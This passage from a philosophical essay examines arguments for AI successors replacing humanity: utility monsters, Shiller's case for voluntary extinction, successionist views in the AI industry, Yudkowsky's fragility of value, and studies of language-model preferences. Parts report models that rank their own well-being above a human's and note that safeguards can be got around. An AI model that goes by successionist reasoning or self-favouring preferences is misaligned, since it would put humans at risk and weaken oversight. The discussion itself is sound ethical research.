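It also isn't obvious why returns should diminish. A millionaire gets less out of an extra thousand pounds than a poor man does, but the maximiser is creating new minds rather than giving more to the same ones, and the thousandth may enjoy its life as much as the first. Giving extra weight to the badly off doesn't make returns diminish either, because a new mind has nothing until somebody creates it. The square roots make sense only if something besides each individual's well-being matters. Variety among minds might be valuable for its own sake, for instance,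 in which case the thousandth mind of the same kind would add very little. But that is a further claim about what is good, and a maximiser who rejects it would again leave human beings with nothing.

### Utility monsters and replaceable animals

Robert Nozick raised the problem in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined utility monsters, creatures that gain far more from other people's sacrifices than those people lose. Utilitarianism then seems to require that "we all be sacrificed in the monster's maw". Nozick thought this showed that something was wrong with utilitarianism. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) quotes the passage.

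Derek Parfit accepted that a life millions of times better than the best human life is hard to imagine, which might suggest that no such monster is possible. But he pointed out that a large enough population has a similar effect, and there is no conceptual limit on a population's size. The thousand modest minds in the example are a monster of this kind because their effect comes from their number.

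Singer came to a related problem through the killing of animals. Suppose a farmer painlessly kills a hen that has had a pleasant life, and replaces her with an equally happy hen that would not otherwise have existed. On the total view, which aims at the greatest total of pleasure over pain no matter who has it, nothing has been lost. In a passage from *Practical Ethics* that appears in the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011), Singer writes that on this view it is as if sentient beings were receptacles, and it doesn't matter if one breaks, provided that the contents go into another without spilling. He warns readers not to take the metaphor too seriously, because pleasure, unlike a liquid, can't exist outside a conscious being. That is true, but the total is still the same after the farmer replaces the hen.

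The total view applies to people as well as hens. In another passage, reprinted in Peped's *Singer on abortion, disability and replaceability* (2012), Singer says that it makes human infants replaceable too. He also discussed an alternative, the prior existence view, which counts only those who already exist or will exist whatever we decide. He once tentatively suggested that the total view might apply to beings who aren't self-conscious and the prior existence view to those who are. He dropped this suggestion in his second edition, according to *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (2009).

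He came to rely instead on what he called the debit view of preferences. On this view, creating a preference is like opening a debt, and satisfying it only pays the debt off. If somebody kills a woman who wanted to finish her novel, creating another person whose wishes all come true can't make up for it, because those wishes only bring the account back to zero. But a person with a thousand preferences, ten of them unsatisfied, scores minus ten, while an empty world scores zero. The debit view protects people from being replaced by happier minds, but it seems to favour a world with nobody in it. McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, gives several reasons why the view is untenable. He still concludes that persons are not replaceable, although some animals and some human beings are.

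Even if he is right about persons, his view protects only those who already exist. Someone can believe that no good elsewhere would make up for killing an existing person, and still see no reason for the current generation to have human children instead of creating digital minds. The human species could then die out without anyone being killed.

### Minds that gain more from less

Shulman and Bostrom think engineers could build something very like Nozick's monster. They call it a super-beneficiary, a being superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources, and they describe nine ways of making one.

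Some of the nine mainly let the same resources support more good lives. Anyone with enough hardware can copy software, so digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime. They need no food or housing. If the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would support 120 times as much life. A digital mind could also think faster than we do, and at a thousand times our speed it would live through a thousand subjective years in one calendar year.

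Designers could also make the lives themselves better. Natural selection probably made human pain more intense than human pleasure, because a few moments in a fire can end an animal's chances of reproducing, while no single meal improves them nearly as much. But designers could create minds that feel pleasure more often than we do, and perhaps more intensely than any human can, without growing bored of it. If well-being consists in getting what one wants, they could create minds with very strong desires, or with desires that are trivially easy to satisfy, such as a desire that at least fourteen stars exist. If it consists in friendship, knowledge and achievement, they could create minds that surpass us in all three.

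The ninth way is to change the size of the mind. If larger minds produce less well-being per unit of resources, the most efficient policy is to build vast numbers of tiny minds; if they produce more, it is to build a few giant ones. The most efficient size is unlikely to be that of a human mind.

These ways are not equally convincing. A mind that is satisfied because fourteen stars exist hardly seems to be flourishing, and most readers will take this as a reason to doubt the theory that well-being is getting what one wants, rather than as a reason to make room for such minds. The savings in cost are harder to dismiss because they matter on almost any theory, provided digital minds can have lives that go well or badly. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, reports a median estimate of 90 per cent for the probability that computer systems capable of subjective experience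 are possible in principle. This supports the premise that something nonhuman can have final value, but leaves open whether anyone will build such a mind and whether it would enjoy its life.

Someone who displaced humans for the sake of efficiency would also have to displace the beings that replaced them whenever a more efficient design came along. Shulman and Bostrom note that someone could delete a digital mind and immediately run the newest edition in its place, and that economic pressure might make this common.

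Once super-beneficiaries exist, Shulman and Bostrom write, a simple utilitarian should transfer all resources to them and "let humanity perish", unless humans are still useful. They don't recommend this themselves. They compare three policies:

| Policy | For a total utilitarian | For ordinary human interests |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to humans | Far worse than the best | The best |
| Everything to super-beneficiaries | The best | Disastrous |
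| 99.99% to super-beneficiaries, 0.01% to humans | About 99.99% as good as the best | Perhaps more than 90% as good as the best |

The figure of 90 per cent depends on digital minds creating so much wealth that a ten-thousandth of it would far exceed everything people have now. In a world of 1,000 units, that share would not support anyone. A strict maximiser must also reject the compromise, since it falls 0.01 per cent short of the maximum. The compromise appeals to people who are unsure which moral theory is true, or who expect the two sides to fight if neither gives way.

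Giving up utilitarianism doesn't fully remove the difficulty. Suppose a government pays everyone the same basic income, and digital minds that copy themselves freely have as good a claim to it as humans do. The payments would have to fall until they were too small to feed a human, even though nobody was maximising anything. To prevent this, the state would have to favour humans or restrict copying. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that restrictions may be fair, because people would surely accept limits on reproduction if humans could produce a baby every few minutes from garden waste.

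### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller accepts a conclusion close to the one that Nozick thought absurd. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) contains an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. It would be wrong to gain a little for ourselves at a much greater cost to future generations, even if our choice affects who those generations will be.
2. Benefits don't differ enough from harms to justify a different rule. So we should greatly improve the lives of future generations when this costs us comparatively little, even if it affects who they will be.
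3. We will be able to create artificial beings whose lives are much better than ours and who use resources more efficiently.
4. Humanity could die out gradually and in comfort, at comparatively little cost to the people alive at the time.
5. So once we can create such beings, we should let humanity die out and give them the resources.

The clause about who will exist is there because large policies change who meets whom and therefore which children are born. If a government burns coal for a century, most of the people who eventually suffer would not otherwise have existed, so the policy hasn't made them worse off. Most people still think the policy wrong. Shiller infers that our obligations to the future can't depend on making particular individuals better or worse off, and that it therefore matters little whether the individuals we create are human.

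He rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could have fewer children than the last, and the final humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He allows that people may have a right to children of their own, and he doesn't claim that replacement is a duty, only that it is "the good and decent thing" for the species to do. He considers it about as plausible that we should end all animal life on Earth for the same reason.

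Shiller assumes only that we ought to make a small sacrifice for a very large gain, not that we ought always to do what is best, so rejecting maximisation isn't enough to answer him.

One weak point is the move from harms to benefits. Shiller observes that most important policies have both good and bad effects on the far future, and that we could adopt hardly any of them if the good effects counted for nothing. This shows that benefits must count for something, but not that they count as much as harms. A person who gives benefits half the weight of harms may refuse a sacrifice that Shiller thinks decent.

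The claim that extinction would do little harm to existing people is also doubtful. Norton's sterilised generation lives very comfortably, but people who want their language, city or family to continue would still lose something they care about. Shiller regards attachment to one's own species as a bias like attachment to one's own race. Even if he is right, frustrating that attachment can still harm the person who has it.

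He answers three other objections. If human imperfections make life deeper, designers could give artificial beings whichever imperfections are worth having. If medicine could perfect human beings instead, they would still need food and land. If diversity is valuable, artificial beings could be more varied than people, and a token number of humans could survive in small communities, which would leave humanity in roughly the same position as the square roots did.

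Shiller names three ways a sceptic might resist his argument: doubting that we could make artificial minds or know that we had, holding that human value is hard to replace, or denying that we owe much to future generations. He admits that one can also read the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, as Nozick read the utility monster. *Eigenism* (2026), for instance, makes the same point about efficiency in order to reject utilitarianism.

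### Successors as an insurance policy

Artificial successors can also appeal to people who want to preserve human value rather than exceed it. Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, hold that human beings collectively have absolute intrinsic value because they are sentient, conscious and rational. Following Kahane, they add that if we are alone in the universe, our extinction might end all value in it. They therefore think that if a slow catastrophe such as runaway climate change made extinction very likely, we should pass on as much of that value as we could.

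Lavazza and Vilaça take their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a mother plans for a robot to learn her sick daughter's manner so thoroughly that it could take the girl's place. In the same way, a robot might learn one person's voice, memories, tastes and affections, and an algorithm would help decide which human traits to pass on. Such robots would probably not be conscious, but Lavazza and Vilaça think they would still save part of what would otherwise be lost. The robots could behave morally and make sacrifices for one another, and they might eventually restart life from chemicals, so that conscious beings would exist again.

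In his commentary, *AI Successors Worth Creating?* (2024), Erler worries that this accepts extinction too quickly, since the same effort might prevent it. He grants that some insurance is reasonable because prevention could fail. His main objection is that a world without consciousness may not be worth insuring. He asks how many of us would want a much longer life if we spent the extra years like sleepwalkers, unaware of anything, even if we became extraordinary writers or chess players. He thinks few would, and that a planet of unconscious experts seems no better.

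This argument is persuasive about the robots' own lives. But if the robots might bring back conscious life, they would still be valuable as a means to it, whether or not they felt anything.

Erler thinks the case would be much stronger if the successors were conscious. If they also preserved our memories and characters closely enough to *be* us, humanity could disappear while the individuals who made it up survived. He calls this a "benign" form of extinction.

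But conscious successors make it harder to keep the plan as a fallback. Lavazza and Vilaça hope for a society that resembles ours with as many of its flaws removed as possible. If that society would be conscious and better than ours, a maximiser will ask why we should wait for the climate to fail before carrying out the plan. Lavazza and Vilaça could reply that human value is "absolute", meaning that no greater amount of value elsewhere makes up for losing it. The total amount of value would then no longer decide the matter, but they would have to explain how much of human value a copy preserves.

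### Successionists and their critics

By 2025, successionism had supporters outside philosophy. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), the journalist Sigal Samuel describes an invitation-only symposium on the "Worthy Successor", an AI so impressive that we would want it to replace us. The AI market researcher Dan Faggella organised the event in New York in September 2025, and people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended. Faggella compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to a torch that carries it, and asked whether we should let AI carry the flame further if it can. A researcher at a major AI company told Samuel that human extinction would be acceptable because AI has learned from human text, so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

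Faggella's image of a flame passing from one torch to another has the same fault as Singer's receptacles. When a person dies, their experience does not pass into a machine. Any experiences the machine has are new. They may be good, but then the case for them rests on the total value, not on anything handed over. The researcher's point about text concerns the inheritance of culture, and it would be just as true if all the readers were gone.

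Samuel objects that value is always value *to* someone, and that "we're valuable to us." This explains why people don't need a cosmic justification for caring about themselves. But digital minds could also be valuable to themselves, and if we can add up what is valuable to each individual, a large enough population of them would still outweigh us. To avoid this conclusion, Samuel also needs Korsgaard's claim that what is good for different individuals can't be added together.

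Critics disagree about what they are opposing. Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, objects that the label covers only people who want independent machines to displace us. It leaves out the many others in Silicon Valley who want human beings to become posthuman by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Torres expects ordinary humans to disappear in either case, because posthumans would find them useless and expensive. That prediction assumes posthumans would care mostly about efficiency. Shulman and Bostrom point out that people already protect minorities that are expensive to support, such as white rhinos and the British royal family.

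An earlier paper, Torres's *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction, Would That Be So Bad?* (2025), shows how easily both sides can agree in words. Nick Bostrom has defined humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". On that definition, a machine that killed every human being and took over the planet would not have caused human extinction, since it is intelligent and comes from Earth. Torres holds that extinction is bad only to the extent that it involves suffering or cuts lives short, and that there would be nothing bad about everyone freely deciding not to have children. On this view, Shiller's voluntary and comfortable extinction would not be bad, but it would not be an improvement either, because the happy lives that come afterwards don't count in its favour.

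In October 2026, Elon Musk posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer's main one. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that the AI researcher Gary Marcus took the post to mean that Musk was ready to replace humans with machines. The post is compatible with that reading but doesn't mention removing anyone.

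A month later, in *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quoted an employee of a big AI lab who expected a superintelligence to rule humanity permanently. He didn't want this, but preferred it to everyone's death. Teslo found that many people in San Francisco regarded handing control to a benevolent AI as one of the better outcomes. This view differs from Faggella's because people can live under a ruler, though it is unclear how long they would live under one that maximised total value.

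It is hard to know how many people hold such views. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) reports that these views have "gradually gained momentum", but its source is Samuel's article, which relied mainly on one symposium and the public statements of well-known technologists. The closest polling evidence is Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans*, a survey of 1,509 American adults in the summer of 2025. It found that 69 per cent were at least somewhat concerned about AI dominating humans, 25 per cent were not concerned at all, and 5 per cent were unfamiliar with the topic. The 25 per cent are not necessarily successionists, since some may think AI domination won't happen. A better poll would describe a peaceful replacement by happier, conscious machines, and ask separately whether it would make the world better and whether people ought to allow it.

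### Which theories of value stop the argument

Some of the positions in the theory of value block displacement, and they do so at different premises:

| Position | Premise it rejects | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Bearer anthropocentrism | Something nonhuman can have final value | Replacing people with happier people |
| Korsgaard: goods don't add up across individuals | More total value makes an outcome better | Extinction that people choose for other reasons |
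| The prior existence view | More total value makes an outcome better, if the extra value lies in new lives | Extinction through people having no children |
| O'Neill: natural value doesn't by itself create obligations | People ought to bring about the best outcome | Giving way to nature where this contributes to human well-being |
| Source anthropocentrism | None | Displacement, if human valuers value totals |
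| Objective value | None | Displacement, if it is objectively true that only totals matter |

Bearer anthropocentrism gives the most direct protection, but only if "human" means members of our species. On Bostrom's definition of humanity, a digital mind would qualify, and a maximiser could prefer it to us without giving up the claim that only humans matter.

Source anthropocentrism gives no such protection, since O'Neill's emotivist can prefer a world without humans, and everyone could come to agree with her. Suppose that all people, after long reflection, valued happiness equally wherever it occurred and wanted as much of it as possible. By their own standard, the world of a thousand other minds would be better than theirs, and on the fixed reading of Lewis's theory it would still be better after the last human had died. Humanity's protection in this case depends on what people happen to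 value rather than on where value comes from, and some people, including Shiller and Faggella, hold values that do not protect it.

Belief in objective value doesn't commit anyone to displacement either. Moore thought that goodness was objective and that we ought to produce as much of it as possible, but he denied that the value of a whole must equal the sum of the values of its parts. Someone who agrees can think that a world with both people and machines is better than the sum of the separate lives in it. Ross also believed in objective goodness, and held that some duties, such as keeping promises, don't come from producing the most good.

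A maximiser who accepts the reasoning about totals can still dispute the numbers. Assigning a value of 20 to each of the other minds assumes that someone has measured everything that makes a life or a world worth having. If value is fragile, a measure that omits one component could be wrong about nearly all of that value.

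## The reply from the complexity of evolved human values

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks that simple measures of value leave out most of what matters. In *Value is Fragile*, an essay from 2009, he argues that a future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless the goals that shape it come, reliably and in detail, from human morals and metamorals. Metamorals are, roughly, the standards people use to revise their morals. His argument can be set out in four steps:

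1. Evolution gave human beings many separate values rather than one aim.
2. Most possible minds wouldn't share these values unless somebody passed them on.
3. There are several human values such that losing just one would leave a future with almost no worth.
4. So a future will very probably be almost worthless unless whoever shapes it inherits human values in detail.

If he is right, the last of the four premises in the argument for replacing human beings is doubtful, because a mind that takes few resources to run may lack something that makes a life worth having.

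### How one goal became many

In *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), Yudkowsky asks why people don't simply want to spread their genes, since that is what natural selection rewards. Creatures with only that goal would eat only because food helps them reproduce, and would see no point in sex with contraception. Yet before the twentieth century nobody had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an organism spreads its genes, including the copies its relatives carry.

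Yudkowsky answers that early brains couldn't have used such a goal. An animal can't work out that a youngster who eats fatty food now will survive the winter and later have young of its own, but it can learn which foods taste good. So selection produced animals that enjoyed the things that usually led to offspring, such as sugar, sex, allies and status. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get what they already enjoyed. People now want these things whether or not they lead to children, and they also want chocolate and recordings of Bach. In his phrase, a single goal "splintered into a thousand shards of desire". He thinks a billion more years of selection might undo this, much as Hanson predicts, and he is glad it hasn't happened yet.

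This is a plausible account of where desires come from, but people don't value everything they desire. Lewis's smoker craves cigarettes and wishes he didn't. *Complexity of value*, a reference page on the discussion site LessWrong, therefore relies on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people seem to value for their own sake, such as knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom and adventure. The items don't seem to reduce to one another. But according to the page, we would have to settle what makes claims about value true before we could establish that value is complex. A hedonist can accept the evolutionary story and still say that pleasure is the only good, and that friendship and Bach matter because people enjoy them.

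### A mind that never gets bored

Suppose a powerful mind has almost every human value but doesn't mind doing the same thing repeatedly. It finds the best possible experience and replays it until the end of time in every part of the universe it can reach. The mind never suffers from the repetition, and each replay is as intense as the first. Yudkowsky thinks this future would be pointless, and that most readers will agree once they picture it.

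Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that has all the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has made a discovery or helped a friend when it has done neither. He imagines another that makes real discoveries but has no experiences, so nobody enjoys them, though he says he isn't sure this is possible.

Yudkowsky's later paper, *Complex Value Systems in Friendly AI* (2011), criticises simple goals for machines. Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) retells one of its examples. The computer scientist Bill Hibbard had suggested building superintelligent machines to maximise human happiness. If such a machine recognised happiness by counting smiles, its easiest option would be to fill the universe with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard and others objected that a machine this confused would hardly count as intelligent. But the machine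 could correctly distinguish smileys from happy people and still produce them, because its builders told it to count smiles. This reply relies on the orthogonality thesis, which holds that a mind of any level of intelligence could have almost any final goal.

Another objection is that any intelligent mind would avoid repetition because it needs to learn. A gambler who faces a row of slot machines and doesn't know which pays best has to try several, but once she is confident that she has found the best one, she should keep playing it. Exploration is useful to her only as a means to winning more. Human boredom is different because people want something new even when they know that the old thing was better. When LessWrong readers discussed the long version of the 2011 paper, *Complex Value Systems are Required to Realize Valuable Futures*, one insisted that efficient optimisers do exhibit boredom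 while they explore. Another reader asked whether this was like saying that they "experience hunger if/when they need to eat to live".

The gambler example explains why a mind without our kind of boredom might settle on one experience, but not why that would be bad. A hedonist who wants the greatest total of pleasure will think the replaying mind has done the right thing, since every replay adds as much pleasure as the last. Yudkowsky's example doesn't refute this hedonist, though it gives everyone else a reason not to let the hedonist design the future.

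### What fragility assumes

Yudkowsky doesn't claim that every loss would be fatal, only that several different losses would be. Whether a loss is fatal depends on how the components of value combine. Suppose there are ten of them, and compare taking their average with multiplying them together:

| What happens to the ten components | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| The future keeps each at 90 per cent | 90% | about 35% |
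| It keeps nine in full and half of the tenth | 95% | 50% |
| It keeps nine in full and loses the tenth | 90% | 0% |

Averaging the goods in a world lets plenty of one make up for a lack of another, whereas multiplying them makes each good a condition of the value of the rest. Fragility requires something like multiplication for at least some components. Consciousness is a good candidate, because if nobody experiences anything, the paintings, jokes and discoveries in that world all seem to lose most of their value. Adventure is a poor candidate, because a world with everything except adventure might still be rather pleasant.

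The argument also depends on the assumption that whoever shapes the future will pursue its goals very hard. A thorough successor that cared about only nine of the ten goods would convert the tenth into more of the other nine, even if it had no hostility towards the tenth. If the successor were less thorough, a fair amount of the tenth might survive by accident.

Even when value is a product, a moderate error in *weighting* one good does limited damage. Suppose that a successor divides all resources among the ten goods in proportion to how much it cares about each, that an equal division would be ideal, and that the value of the result is the product of the ten shares. If the successor cares half as much as it should about one good, the future still has about 84 per cent of the ideal value. If it cares a tenth as much, the future has about 26 per cent, and if it doesn't care at all, none.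 Joe Carlsmith (2024), in *An Even Deeper Atheism*, cites a related remark by the researcher Katja Grace, that Yudkowsky's examples are rather specific ways for values to be slightly different. In each of them, something is missing altogether.

Yudkowsky could answer that a successor might give a good the right weight but be wrong about what that good is. It might devote a tenth of the universe to "friendship" but count talking to a flattering puppet as friendship, and so produce no friendship at all. This is a better reason to worry about small errors, but it concerns mistakes about what a good is, and some of those matter much more than others.

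### How hard a great future is to reach

The philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a more general model in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. They describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion wonderfully happy people who can do almost anything that doesn't harm others, with no war and very little animal suffering. They argue that it could still fall far short of the best achievable future. Its inhabitants might own digital minds that ought to be free. They might all live nearly identical lives when variety matters, or spend their resources on art and friendship when only bliss matters. Avoiding one of these mistakes often means making another, so no future is safe on every moral view, and its inhabitants might never notice what was wrong.

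In the model, value is the product of several independent dimensions, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The average score on each dimension is 0.5, so the expected value with N dimensions is 0.5^N. With five dimensions, this is about 0.03. A future better than 99.9 per cent of others scores about 0.48, while one better than 75 per cent scores only 0.034. MacAskill and Moorhouse call a future "mostly great" if it achieves at least half the value of the best feasible one. If the best feasible future scores 0.48, only about 1.5 per cent of futures in the model are mostly great.

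The result depends a good deal on the assumption that the dimensions are independent. A society that reflects carefully on how to treat digital minds will probably reflect carefully on other things too. In the extreme case, where all five dimensions always have the same score, about 13 per cent of futures are mostly great by the same standard, over eight times as many as if the dimensions were independent.

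Saying that the best future is more than twice as good as common-sense utopia also implies that a coin toss between the best future and extinction would be better than having common-sense utopia for certain. Most people would surely refuse the coin toss. Forethought's essay admits that its conclusion isn't intuitively obvious, but argues that most plausible moral theories are "fussy", meaning that they count few futures as close to the best. For example, if value grows in proportion to the resources put to good use, an ideal civilisation that filled only our galaxy would achieve one part in 20 billion of the possible value. Someone who refuses the coin toss has a reason to doubt the theory that implies this.

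This conclusion is weaker than Yudkowsky's in two ways. First, a future can achieve a tiny fraction of what was possible and still be very good. A comment in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* warns against imagining such futures as barren, since our own world with all the harm removed might be one of them. Second, a small target can be easy to hit for people who aim at it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) points out that very few ways of shaping metal produce an aeroplane, but aeroplanes are common because people set out to build them.

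The model gives no reason to favour human values either. It implies that most futures miss the target, but not that human values point to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse think people might keep the values of the early twenty-first century and so miss most of what further reflection would have taught them. They also think values might drift away from human ones and become worthless.

### Intelligent octopuses

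Why should *human* values be the ones a good future needs? There are at least three answers, and Yudkowsky's essay contains traces of all of them:

- **Cause.** Good things come about only when somebody who values them works to produce them, and human beings are the ones who do.
- **Record.** Human minds contain the only information about what is good, so if that information disappears, nobody will be able to aim at it.
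- **Ground.** Things are good because human values favour them.

Suppose that a plague kills every human next year. Hundreds of millions of years later, the descendants of octopuses have developed art and science, having inherited nothing from us. They paint with the colours of their own skin, argue about the age of the sea, and look after their injured. Most people would say that this future contains a great deal of value, but Yudkowsky's thesis, taken literally, implies that it contains almost none. Carlsmith makes a similar complaint in passing when he calls the thesis an insult to dolphins, bonobos and the nearest aliens.

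The octopuses are a counterexample to the causal answer, because the values that produced their paintings weren't ours. Human beings are a counterexample too, because we came into existence before there were any human values to guide the process. Yudkowsky recognises this when he calls the stupidity of evolution "morally miraculous". He can add that no such accident could happen if a machine turned all matter into paperclips. That is a good reason to fear the machine, but it doesn't show that every good future has to descend from us.

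The information that Yudkowsky wants to preserve may not be in human minds alone. If someone burns the only copy of a recipe, the dish is just as good, and another cook may invent it again. Similarly, the octopuses could have learned that curiosity and kindness are worth having without reading our books. Yudkowsky writes that any criterion of improvement would be found "in our brains, and our brains alone". This is true of the complete human criterion, with all its quirks, but not of everything that matters if the octopuses would recognise much of what we call improvement.

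The third answer is a form of source anthropocentrism, so it makes the octopus world good if our values favour it, which they seem to. On the fixed reading of Lewis's theory, if we approve of the octopuses' art now, it will be good when they make it, whatever they value. So even if human values make things good, good things can exist without anyone inheriting those values. Yudkowsky himself says he would welcome a galaxy full of strange beings whose life stories he could never understand.

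His conclusion is therefore best read as a claim about probability, that a good future is very unlikely if our successors don't inherit their values from us. How unlikely depends on where the successors come from. The octopuses had to find food, avoid predators and learn from their mistakes, and these pressures might have given them curiosity and some dislike of repetition. Most living octopuses are solitary, so their descendants might never have come to care about friendship. Few people would call their world worthless for that reason, which suggests that friendship isn't one of the goods we should multiply everything else by. A machine built to maximise one number has no such history, so we have less reason to hope that it would create a good future.

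### Whether other people would do better

If small differences in values are disastrous, other human beings may be as dangerous as machines. Carlsmith develops this objection through a version of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming at it. Two sets of values can lead to the same ordinary choices but to very different worlds when someone has the power to reshape everything. He borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, in which several San Francisco Bay Area train lines share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland, so it doesn't matter which train you take for that stretch. After that, one goes to Richmond and another to Warm Springs, at opposite ends of the network.

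Human moral views may diverge in the same way. A classical utilitarian and a negative utilitarian both want to relieve a headache, but with enough power the first would fill the universe with bliss, while the second might prefer to empty it. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be content with endlessly repeated bliss or pleasant illusions, and on Yudkowsky's view their ideal future would be worth almost nothing. Even two classical utilitarians might differ slightly over which pleasure is best. Carlsmith asks whether most people are therefore "paperclippers" relative to one another, and whether we should distrust even our own later selves, whose values will have changed a little.

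One reply is that people would agree if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith calls this a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended. Humans share bodies, genes and ways of learning, but these similarities have not been shown to be enough to produce agreement. Many human values are also partial. Bob wants good things for Bob and Sally wants them for Sally, and reflection may not change that.

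Giving a good too little weight is different from leaving it out, and most moral disagreements seem to be about weight. One person cares more about liberty and another about equality, but few people care nothing about either. If so, most of us could live quite happily in a future that somebody else had designed, unless the designer had a very simple theory and unlimited power to carry it out. Carlsmith himself thinks a great many people would do far better than a paperclip maximiser.

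He also thinks much of the danger depends on assuming that a single agent controls everything. People with different values already live together, partly because nobody can rearrange the whole world. A reader of his essay adds that ordinary population growth fills the world with people who don't share our exact values, and that this doesn't seem bad for us. But dividing power isn't enough. A world divided between a paperclip maximiser and a staple maximiser would be hardly any better than one containing only paperclips. Someone who cares about better things must have enough power to protect them.

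### How much of this evolution gave us

Yudkowsky attributes human values to "the long history of humanity" as well as evolution, and history may matter more than his argument suggests. Forethought's essay notes that since the beginning of farming most people have lived in societies that practised slavery, the subjugation of women or brutal punishment, often without seeing anything wrong. Those people had much the same evolved drives as we do, so a successor that inherited only the drives could build any of their societies. Some of what Yudkowsky most wants to preserve, such as the conviction that it is wrong to enslave a mind for being different, became widespread very recently.

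A successor could therefore inherit our culture without being our biological descendant, as Moravec's machines would. But culture changes, so anyone who wants to preserve human values has to say which century's values they mean. Yudkowsky, who mentions metamorals, can reply that a future that inherited our ways of criticising values could improve on the present ones, as people did when they turned against slavery. But then the values a successor starts with matter less, and it is harder to say in advance what would count as a failure to inherit ours.

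Street's argument gives one reason to doubt that having evolved makes a value worth protecting. Another is that natural selection gave people a taste for revenge as well as curiosity and tenderness. Yudkowsky ends his essay on evolution by admitting that even the tastes by which we judge evolution came from evolution, and asks, "So what?" He is right that an embarrassing origin doesn't discredit a value, but by the same reasoning a long and intricate history doesn't count in its favor. We have to defend curiosity by saying what is good about it, and that gives us a reason to welcome it in an octopus or a machine as well.

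### What language models have learned from us

Yudkowsky wrote these texts before large language models, which learn by predicting the next words in vast amounts of human writing. Heylighen argues that this training has already passed on many of our values. Organisms evolved what he calls vicarious selectors, internal mechanisms that reject a bad option before it does harm, as when a bitter taste makes an animal spit out a poisonous berry. Human values are a large collection of such mechanisms, and they shape what people write. A model that has learned to continue human text will therefore complete "Killing innocent people is" with "wrong" far more readily than with "a type of motor sport". If asked to design a paperclip factory, it wouldn't suggest using people as raw material, because nothing in its training makes that a plausible next step. Heylighen concludes that the orthogonality thesis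 doesn't apply to language models.

If he is right, premise 2 matters less than it seemed, because engineers don't pick minds at random from all the possible ones. But the orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are *possible*, so one well-behaved system doesn't refute it. Predicting what people write is also different from caring about what they care about. A model that has learned from propaganda and murder mysteries can continue those too. Heylighen accepts that users can get around a model's safeguards, and he says that models have only "acquired preferences", without the bodily needs that make an organism's values its own.

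Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, offer some support for the first half of his argument. They asked OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and a broadly representative sample of Americans to read pairs of life stories, which differed in things like income, longevity and working conditions, and choose the life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's did. This may be because a model trained on millions of writers comes closer to the average than another person with individual tastes. Still, the result suggests that the model had learned a good deal about what people want from their lives.

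Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) report more troubling results in *Utility Engineering*. They gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which each model preferred. For each model, they then looked for scores that would reproduce its choices, with a bell curve of possible scores for each outcome. Such scores fitted larger models' choices better. The largest models preferred A to B, B to C and C to A in fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled triples. Larger models' preferences also resembled one another more closely, perhaps because the models had learned from similar text.

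Some of the preferences were ones hardly anyone would choose to pass on. Mazeika and colleagues estimated how many lives in one country a model would trade for a life in another. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth roughly ten American ones, and that the model's own well-being mattered more than a middle-class American's. The same model might deny having these preferences if asked directly.

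Later tests give reasons to doubt that these numbers describe a settled system of values:

| Test | What the researchers changed or measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trhlik and colleagues | Whether the model was choosing as part of a news article, Reddit post, school essay or video script | Exchange rates between outcomes moved by a factor of 2.47 at the median |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Whether a model wrote better when success would bring about an outcome it preferred | Judges favoured that version 51.2 per cent of the time, no better than chance |
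| *Multiple latent orderings* | Whether random noise could explain a model's inconsistent choices | It couldn't, even with the same wording and order of options |

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) collected over 1.2 million choices from five models. The broad order of outcomes stayed much the same across tasks, but the finer rankings and the exchange rates did not. The models also appear to value lives more equally when they reason before answering. Mazeika, quoted in a LessWrong discussion, *Frontier LLM race sex exchange rates*, says this brings the exchange rates much closer to one.

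In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) reproduced the coherent rankings in seven models. They then asked each model for essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations, and told it that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work won a competition. Offering an outcome near the top of the model's ranking produced no better work than offering one near the bottom. The models could do better, because when the researchers urged them to try hard, judges preferred the result 76.8 per cent of the time. So a model's ranking of outcomes may have little influence on what it does outside the questionnaire.

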